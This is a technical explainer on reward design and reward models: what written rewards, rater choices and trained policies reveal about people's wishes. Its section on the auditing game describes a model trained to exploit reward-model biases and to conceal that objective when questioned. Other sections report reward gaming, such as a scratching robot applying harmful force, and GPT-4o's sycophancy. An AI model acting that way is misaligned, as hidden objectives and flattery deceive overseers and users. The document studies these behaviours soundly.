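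Some of the information in a reward tuned by trial and error is about the training method its designer used. Booth and colleagues trained agents on all 5,196 rewards with two different discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. One reward produced a total score of 232,055 with one learning algorithm and 107 with another. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

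### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice, an engineer, builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it, and the robot later drives into some.

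The method starts with a model of how designers choose rewards. It assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if a robot that followed it, in the environment she was thinking of, would do what she really wants:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)]), where the robot picks its route ξ with probability π(ξ | w̃, M̃)

- M̃ is the training environment, which is the map that Alice had in mind.
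- w̃ is the list of weights that she wrote, and w\* is the list that would express what she really wants.
- φ(ξ) counts the features of a route ξ, such as its steps on grass, so w\* · φ(ξ) is the route's true value to Alice.
- π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is the probability that a robot with her written reward would take that route on her map.
- β measures how good she is at writing rewards. At zero she picks at random, and as it grows she almost always picks the best one available.

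The robot knows w̃ and wants to know w\*, so it applies Bayes' rule:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is how plausible the robot found the weights w beforehand, and φ̃ is the average feature count of the behavior Alice's reward produces on her map. Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Dividing by Z̃(w) matters because, under some objectives, every route scores highly. Such an objective would fit any reward Alice wrote, so her choice is no evidence for it.

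β sets how much a written reward can reveal about what its designer wants. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want the robot to avoid grass or to seek it, and can write only a reward for one or the other. If the behavior she wants is worth 1 to her and the opposite is worth 0, she writes the right reward with probability e^β/(e^β + 1).

| β | Chance that she writes the right reward | Bits about what she wants |
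|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 |

Alice's map contains no lava, so every route on it has a lava count of zero. The lava weight therefore drops out of both φ̃ and Z̃, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change. Her reward gives the robot no information about lava, even if it assigns lava a weight of 0. A robot that took the reward literally would conclude that she is indifferent to lava.

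Being uncertain about lava isn't enough to make the robot avoid it. Suppose the robot thinks the true lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximized its expected reward would still drive through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample many possible weights and choose the route that does best when each step is scored using the worst sampled weight for that step. The worst weight for lava is −10, so the robot goes around it.

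"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on randomly generated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of ground. In another, it had two sets of sensors that agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In both versions, the robots that used inverse reward design mostly stayed out of the lava, while those that took the reward literally drove into it much more often.

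In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava and received only 50 numbers for each square. The designer's reward gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The results were about as good as in the simple versions when a simple formula, fitted to examples of these three types, turned the 50 numbers into rewards. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three types, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

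No person wrote any of these rewards. In the simple versions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues picked the written reward at random, so the experiment shows how the method behaves when its assumptions hold, but doesn't test whether real designers fit them. They acknowledge that the robot's caution would also make it avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold, as carefully as lava. The method needs the true objective to be among those the robot considers, and it assumes that designers make random errors, although real people make systematic ones.

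### Which designer to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't separate goals from mistakes. The formula gets around this by assuming in advance how the designer makes mistakes. With a negative β, the same written reward would be evidence for the opposite objective.

Booth and colleagues' study supports part of the assumption. When food and water were in neighboring corners, 83% of participants' rewards were valid, but only 47% were valid when food and water were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues cite this tendency for rewards to work in easy situations and fail in others as support for inverse reward design. But 17% of the rewards failed even in the easy layouts, and some of the failures had a systematic cause, because most participants rated situations one at a time.

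Published driving rewards fit the assumption less well, because many of them favor crashing in the same simulators where the designers tuned them. The designers were satisfied because their learning algorithms never found the best strategy for the reward. A robot using the formula would therefore need information about which algorithm the designer used and how long it trained, since π stands for the behavior the designer expected. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the original paper, states that the method takes as known the written reward, the set of rewards the designer could have chosen, and the behavior each would produce.

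Asking for more evidence reduces the dependence on any one reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, which only has to work there. The robot multiplies the evidence from all of them:

P(w | all written rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × P(w̃₂ | w, M₂) × …

This works if the designer's errors are independent once the true objective is fixed. If Alice forgets about lava on every map, the robot learns no more about lava from ten rewards than from one. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses this with a program that proposes new environments, chosen to reveal as much as possible about the true weights, and asks the designer for a reward that works in each. It might propose a map with lava, prompting Alice to consider it. Like the adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in training, the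 program looks for situations in which possible objectives conflict, but here a person supplies the answer.

The person who writes the reward may also not be the one whose wishes matter. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studies reinforcement learning practitioners who must choose a reward on behalf of someone else, such as an expert in the field. The practitioners saw the expert's ranking of 12 episodes of the hunger and thirst game, and in some rounds also a score for how well each candidate reward reproduced that ranking. The reward they picked could therefore be evidence of the expert's wishes only to the extent that the ranking was.

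Language models increasingly write the rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes several reward functions as code from a task description, then revises the best one after seeing how well robots trained on each perform. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight candidates led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. Most of the rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

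For these systems, the assumption behind inverse reward design holds in a narrow sense, because the search usually keeps whichever reward leads to the best results in the training environment. But for many of these systems, designers measure results by a benchmark score, and the paper found that a policy can score well while behaving in ways people don't want. Of 67 simulated humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

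The data-processing inequality implies that a reward written this way can reveal no more about the person's wishes than the task description, the environment's code and the search feedback do. It can also carry information about the language model that wrote it. A learner using Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula would need one model of the language model's habits and errors and another of the person who described the task.

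## Reward models trained on human judgments

Hopper's designers had a formula for hopping, but nobody has one for a good answer to an open-ended question. AI companies therefore ask people to choose between answers, then train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model's scores serve as rewards for training a language model, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

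### From choices to scores

A rater sees a prompt and two answers, and picks the better answer. According to Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, developers typically write guidelines about qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, which crowdworkers then interpret. The reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. *BiasReducer* (2026) writes it as

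r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where h is the list of numbers with which the network represents the prompt x and the answer y, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant.

A logistic formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(rater picks y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

If the answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the formula converts the difference of 1.5 into an 82% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring one. Training minimizes −log of the probability that the network gave to the rater's actual choice. In base 2, this is the information in the choice, which is 0.29 bits if the rater picks the higher-scoring answer and 2.45 bits if the rater picks the other. Each update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability that the network had given to the rejected answer. That probability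 is 0.18 if the rater picks the higher-scoring answer and 0.82 if not, so surprising choices change the network more.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences. The scale does matter, because a difference of 1.5 always means an 82% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

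### How much the network can store

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post from OpenAI, write that reward models learn from millions of human judgments. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so two million choices carry at most two million bits. Disagreement among raters lowers that limit. If three raters in four would pick the more popular answer, each choice gives 1 − H(0.25), or 0.19 bits, about which answer is more popular, and the total falls to at most 380,000 bits. In the mathematics example, by contrast, 20 bits were enough to single out one objective among a million. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 billion bits, far more than the judgments provide.

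Human judgments also cover subjects that a right-or-wrong checker does not. Almost any designer would accept 77 as the sum of the primes below 20, but a choice between a blunt answer and a soothing one depends much more on who is choosing and what the guidelines told them to value. A larger share of the information in human judgments is therefore about the people who made them or wrote the guidelines.

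### Four levels of access

How much of this store anyone can reach depends on their access to the reward model.

| Access | What it exposes | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores through the weight update | One number for each answer the policy happens to write, which the policy never reads | A language model in training |
| Scores on chosen outputs | One number for any answer, for as many answers as desired | A researcher who can query the model |
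| Gradients | Roughly how the score would change with each small edit to an answer | Someone who can run the network backward |
| Full weights | Every step of the calculation behind a score | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |

A policy in training has the weakest access to the reward model. As with a right-or-wrong checker, information from the reward model reaches the weight update only through the adjusted score, a single number that combines everything the reward model responds to.

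A bias toward bold text shows how much harder this mixing makes it to detect a reward model's preferences. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that adding bold text raised an answer's score by an average of 0.39 points in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. Suppose other differences between answers make scores vary by about 5 points. By the squared-gap rule, a policy that sees only the scores of its own varied answers needs on the order of (5/0.39)², or 160, answers to detect the effect. A researcher can remove most of the noise by scoring the same answer with and without bold text. The policy also stops writing the kinds of answers that score badly, so it gets little information about how the reward model would rank them.

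If each comparison between outputs ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, ten well-chosen comparisons could in principle identify one preference out of a thousand. Wang and colleagues automated a search of this kind. One language model proposed features that might raise scores, and others rewrote answers to add or remove each feature. The search kept features that raised the reward model's scores but made answers worse according to a separate language-model judge. The reward model Skywork-V2-8B often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. It also scored answers about made-up events 2.5 points higher on average when they included invented details, though the judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time. The preference for triple spaces is weak evidence of what the designers wanted, since it more likely comes from a gap in the training data.

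Gradients speed up the search for high-scoring answers. A three-token answer from a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens has 768,000 possible one-token swaps, and a gradient estimates the effect of all of them at once. Christian and colleagues used this method on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one small reward model, the best single token scored 4.6, while the search found a three-token answer that scored 9.4, the word "LIFE" with formatting marks and a period.

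With the full weights, researchers can trace a score to its parts. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures how much each component of the network contributes along w. *SAFER* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split internal activity into many separate features, to find the features related to safety. BiasReducer changes only w. But having the weights doesn't guarantee that researchers understand them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models still had biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and that some failures resisted simple edits like BiasReducer's.

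### Scoring every word

Christian and colleagues showed how much a reward model's scores alone can reveal. They used ten high-ranking open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary (128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as a complete answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Of two models from the same developer, the one based on Google's Gemma 2 scored "LOVE" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest.

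The lowest scores also differed, going mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model and mostly to fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness influenced the first model more, and training for helpfulness the second. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, probably because those words often appear in rejected answers. If so, those scores reveal a flaw in how the developers collected their data rather than an intended objective.

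The reward models' scores matched human rankings only loosely. The human rankings came from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation between the users' ranking and a reward model's was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.55 between pairs of reward models. People ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models placed it around 320th on average. The site's users weren't a representative sample and could see pictures, so some disagreement was likely anyway. But the reward models agreed more with each other than with these people, so some of what they share may not come from human taste.

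A reward model's preferences come partly from the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same human judgments with the same settings. The Llama versions still ranked words about achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed early in training and then stayed about the same. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and a similar gap between models based on Alibaba's Qwen and the other two remained even then. The language models showed the same difference in their word probabilities before any preference training.

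Someone who took "love" and "freedom" to be the values of two groups of raters would therefore have been largely wrong. Because of the data-processing inequality, a reward model's scores can't reveal more about the raters than the model learned from them, and the scores don't show which preferences came from the raters and which came from pretraining text.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to opinion survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models tended to match the same groups best, notably people from the American South and people with less formal education. This doesn't show that the raters whose judgments trained the models came from those groups, because Elle compared the scores with survey respondents' answers, not the raters'.

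### Turning a reward model into written rules

Sodhi and colleagues tried to describe a whole reward model in words. Their method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), searches for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, that makes a language-model judge choose as the reward model does. It needs only the reward model's scores. For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability that the first is better, and so does the judge when it follows the rubric. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimizes

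average over pairs of KL(reward model's probabilities, judge's probabilities)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the average extra surprise from predicting with the judge's probabilities when the reward model's are the true ones. If the reward model gives an answer a probability of 82% and the judge gives it 60%, the divergence is 0.16 bits. The divergence is zero if they agree exactly.

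The search uses reinforcement learning. A language model writes several candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs. Each rubric's reward measures how closely the judge's choices match the reward model's. An update makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the successful ones, and a review of what worked goes into the prompt for the next round.

Like any policy, the rubric writer receives one number per attempt, but that number is far more useful to it because each attempt describes the reward model and the score averages over many comparisons. Its prompt also includes information about earlier results. An ordinary policy writes answers for users, so its rewards never test a description of the reward model.

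Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on two groups of people. One resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The best rubrics differed in revealing ways:

| | General users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | Addressing the request directly | Giving exactly what the user asked for, with few extras |
| Accuracy | Fourth of eight criteria, after usable content and proactive help | Second of six criteria, with penalties for invented details |
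| Tone | Confident, warm, and accepting of the user's premise | Natural, without too much validation |
| Uncertainty | May penalize refusing to guess when the user invites speculation | Prefers a targeted question to a half-answer |

In the first rubric, concrete content is "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". A policy trained on that reward model could learn to give confident answers with mistakes that users don't notice. The expert rubric also penalizes false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

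These differences come from the tasks as well as the raters, because the two groups saw different prompts and answers. In chain-rule terms, some of the information came from the tasks. For instance, an expert group that had received more requests for dangerous information would have given the search more evidence about refusals.

The rubrics reproduced many, but far from all, of the reward model's choices. For the general users, rubrics fitted to the reward model's choices reached about 76% accuracy on new comparisons, against about 64% for rubrics fitted to the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in individual judgments, which gives the search a cleaner target. If the errors are symmetrical, 76% agreement provides about 0.20 bits of information per comparison and 64% about 0.06. In the main experiments, accuracy means agreement with the reward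 model. If it means the same here, the measure favors rubrics fitted to that model, and the gap overstates how much better they describe the users.

A 500-word rubric contains about 2,000 bits, at the 3 bits per token that Ord estimated for text late in pretraining. So a few thousand bits, given to a judge that can already apply concepts like "relevance" and "tone", can reproduce three in four of the reward model's choices. The rest are noise, or reflect details that a short rubric leaves out. ARGO finds one rubric for a whole domain, which may be too coarse if people want different things from a sales report and a legal document. Early rubrics for the expert group contained elaborate caps and overrides, which the judge tended to misapply. Later ones dropped most of these and matched the reward model better, so the search favors rules that a judge can apply, whether or not the reward model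 works that way. It is unclear whether training on an edited rubric would remove an unwanted behavior from the policy.

In a separate test, a reward model trained on people's ratings of web pages gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons were broken. The designers presumably wanted working buttons, but the raters had been comparing how the pages looked.

### Reading the reward back from a trained policy

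A policy meets the reward model one score at a time, yet the scores can leave much of its preferences in the policy's behavior. Many training methods reward the policy for high scores and penalize it for moving away from its starting point. In theory, the best policy under that arrangement is

π_after(y | x) ∝ π_before(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers to a prompt each start at 10%, and training moves one to 20% and the other to 5%. Their ratio has changed by a factor of four, so their scores differ by β × ln 4, or 1.39 if β is 1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model would expect raters to prefer the first answer 80% of the time. Without knowing β, an observer learns only the order of the two scores and, by comparing other pairs, their relative sizes.

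In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct five known reward models from the behavior of language models trained on them. For each reward model, they trained a new network to pick out the trained language model's answer from a group of five, where the other four came from the language model before this training. The new network's scores agreed with the true reward model on 84% to 88% of answer pairs. Rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 sample pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, but gains beyond that were small. As with other inverse reinforcement learning, the reconstructed reward can explain the behavior without matching the original.

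An earlier attempt on a narrower task is less convincing. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to avoid toxic text and recovered reward functions that predicted human judgments with up to 85% accuracy. But their method compared non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original one. Sorting the outputs this way already supplied the preference for non-toxic text, so the accuracy can't be attributed entirely to the trained model's behavior.

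Both methods require samples from before and after training. An outside investigator can collect them, but a trained policy normally has no copy of its earlier version to compare with. The preferences are in its weights as habits, and raters' habits can pass into finished models this way.

### Fifty-two biases learned from documents

A model can learn about reward models much more directly by reading about them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The model exploited what it believed were biases in reward models and hid that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues recreated the model using Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

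Sheshadri and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 fictional reward-model biases. For example, the documents claimed that reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and that they penalize a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin. The researchers then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The preferred answers were those that exploited the most biases. They held out five biases by removing every example where one of them applied. Finally, they trained the model to hide its objective when questioned, in line with another bias in the documents, that reward models severely punish any mention of flaws in their own training.

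DPO made the model exploit the biases more often, including the five held-out ones. Before the last training stage, automated questioning could get the model to explain its habits by citing reward-model biases and an invented Oxford study. Afterwards, it almost never admitted to exploiting the biases, even when the questioner already knew them. The beliefs were still detectable without relying on the model's own explanations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the word probabilities of a model from the auditing game with those of a reference model. The words that stood out included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI".

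No preference pair involved the five held-out biases, so the model must have learned their content from the documents. The pairs added only a tendency to act on what the documents described. They did this better than imitation, since a version trained only to copy high-reward answers didn't generalize to the held-out biases. The tendency may have amounted to very few bits of information, because the model already had the list of biases and needed only to learn that using it earned reward.

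Learning the same list from scores alone would have been far slower. Suppose one prompt in 500 asks for a savory recipe and the model adds chocolate to one such recipe in 200. It would try the combination once in 100,000 episodes, and the score would depend on everything else in the answer as well as the chocolate. A document can state the rule in one sentence. The model would also have to write Kotlin code, give country populations and recommend movies before it could learn anything from the scores about the biases in those areas.

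The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a model could discover a real reward model's biases by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues instructed the model to produce biased answers for the preference pairs, and they designed the rewards to agree with the documents. Rewards from a real reward model would have contradicted many of the 52 claims, because human raters seldom want, for example, chocolate in a savory dish. Whether contradictory rewards make a model give up a belief about its grader depends on how often its answers test that belief.

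## Traces of human raters in trained models

When a company trains a model on people's judgments, the model may pick up some of their preferences. Researchers have evidence that models carry traces an outside analyst can detect, and that these traces affect behavior, although many seem to come from the company's procedures or from earlier stages of training rather than from particular raters. Neither finding would show that a model can infer anything about its raters, and the case for that is much weaker.

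### Why chatbots "delve"

Between 2020 and 2024, the frequency of "delves" in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that had spiked without an obvious scientific reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used much more often than human authors. The words were rarer in Wikipedia and news text than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which makes pretraining text an unlikely source of the overuse, although OpenAI hasn't published its training data.

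One popular theory for why language models overuse words such as "delve" was that companies hired raters in countries such as Nigeria, where these words might be more common. Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which they were especially common. But their samples for most varieties held only about a million words each, and "delve" occurred less than once per million words in PubMed abstracts from 2020, so this test could easily have missed a difference.

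*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) examines human raters' role in word overuse by comparing two versions of Llama 3.2. Meta only pretrained the Base version, but also trained the Instruct version on example answers and human preferences. Each version completed 9,853 PubMed abstracts from their first halves. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's. Of 32 words that earlier studies had linked to AI writing, 28 were more common in Instruct's text than in Base's.

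Juzek and Ward then had Instruct write many versions of the same abstracts and picked 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version had many of the words Instruct uses unusually often and the other had few. To choose between the versions, they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there. After they removed careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices were for the version with more of the words.

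A 52.4% preference is a very small effect. Each choice gives only about 0.0017 bits of information about which version raters prefer, so an observer would need at least 430 choices to get the direction right 95% of the time. But reward models train on far more choices than that, and reinforcement learning can amplify what they learn. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.096. If the penalty strength β is 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of the favored version by e^(0.096/0.05), or 6.8.

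The experiment shows only that raters could have caused the overuse. Instruct's training included example answers as well as preferences, so the comparison with Base can't separate their effects. The versions in a pair may also have differed in other aspects of style. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. In the 2024 study, participants from India tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward suspect that people now associate such words with chatbots. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", which could reflect such a change in taste or a deliberate correction by developers.

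Even if raters did cause models to overuse certain words, the overuse may reveal more about the raters' working conditions than about the raters themselves. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat such words as a sign of quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, so a company wouldn't detect the bias by checking whether its raters agree with each other.

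Evidence from other languages also leaves the cause open. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's writing with human news text. According to a summary in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the model overused a verb meaning "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages. Either preference data or example answers that were mostly in English could produce this pattern.

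Em dash use also differs between companies' models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1, 9.09 from Claude Opus 4.6 and none from Meta's Llama models. It attributes the differences to training on human feedback. Such counts could help identify a model's maker, but they are weak evidence about raters. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI adjusted how often ChatGPT uses em dashes in response to users' preferences, so the count partly reflects a company decision.

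### Flattery

Sycophancy is a stronger candidate for a rater effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when raters' preferences make a reward model favor agreement. Their result covers pairs of answers in which one agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the raters fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward favors agreement on average exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs, are positive. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten (log-odds of 0.20), but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous (log-odds of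 −2.94). The average is −0.11, so the reward favors correction even though raters usually favored agreement.

For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. Keeping only the highest-scoring of several generated answers made the answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

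Raters' tastes seem to have affected ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's underlying model, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

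The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from the same people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Independent raters would be less likely to hold the same belief.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found evidence against raters as the main cause. They tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. One of their three benchmarks measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion:

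| Model | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across all three benchmarks, models trained only on example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that the same reward can increase sycophancy on some prompts and reduce it on others. OLMo 3's largest increase in sycophancy came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

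Raters may still have influenced the smaller models indirectly. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, and these could have passed on their own raters' preferences. Yang and colleagues couldn't check this because the makers of the larger models haven't published their training methods. The preference data also leaned toward flattery, as the preferred answers in all three model families activated an internal direction linked to sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did.

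### Opinions and values

The evidence that opinions come from raters is weaker still. The reward models that Elle tested tended to match the same demographic groups. When the groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67. The models had different developers, so the similarity is unlikely to come from one company's raters. How closely a model matched people depended more on the model than on the group. In a separate dataset of conversations, the models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

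When Christian and colleagues trained their Llama and Gemma reward models on a second preference dataset that had no overlap with the first, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models changed little. This suggests that raters' values don't strongly shape a reward model, since replacing the raters should otherwise change it. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, though the team's training method may have helped preserve the difference.

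### What averaging does to disagreement

Raters don't all want the same thing, but companies usually train reward models on pooled choices that don't identify the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another.

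Suppose a chatbot can give a blunt, balanced or soothing reply to a weak business plan. From best to worst, 60% of raters rank the replies blunt, balanced, soothing. The other 40% rank them balanced, soothing, blunt.

| Answer | Beats blunt | Beats balanced | Beats soothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Soothing | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

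The reward model ranks balanced first, blunt second and soothing last, even though 60% of raters prefer blunt to balanced. No rater has this ranking, so an observer would be wrong to treat the reward as one person's objective.

Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the majority pretended to like balanced least, the averages would become 60% for blunt, 50% for soothing and 40% for balanced, and their favorite would win. Their choices would then mislead anyone trying to infer what they want.

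Averaging also loses information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income US students. Suppose all users value essay tips at 1, while 80% value grant information at 0 and the other 20% value it at 10. Grant information is worth 2 on average and essay tips only 1, but 80% of comparisons favor the tips, so the reward model scores the tips higher by ln 4, or 1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

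An analyst can detect that raters were divided. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, using an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores when the model was trained on only the helpfulness comparisons, 77% with only the harmlessness comparisons, and 53% with both. An analyst could infer from the drop that something unrecorded had affected the choices, but could not identify it.

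The conflicting instructions also affected what the reward model preferred. The researchers tested ordinary reward models, which give one score, on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. The model trained on both sets preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on the harmlessness set. Since the two sets came from the same project, this difference mostly reflects the instructions. To attribute a difference to the raters themselves, a company would have to keep groups of raters separate, as OpenAI did with ordinary users and experts in the ARGO experiments.

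### Testing for a single record

A model can also carry a trace of one judgment. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a record tries to find out whether a developer used it in training. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed such an attack for preference records, which consist of a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂. The attacker compares the trained model with a reference model, usually the version from before preference training, and calculates

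score = π_trained(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) − π_trained(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)

A high score means that training made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, which suggests that the record was in the training data.

Feng and colleagues measured success as the chance that a random record from the training data scores higher than a random one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared DPO with PPO, which uses the records only to train a reward model. One dataset contained questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites, and the other IMDB movie reviews.

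| Model and data | Success after DPO | Success after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Stack Exchange | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, Stack Exchange | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, movie reviews | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B, movie reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |

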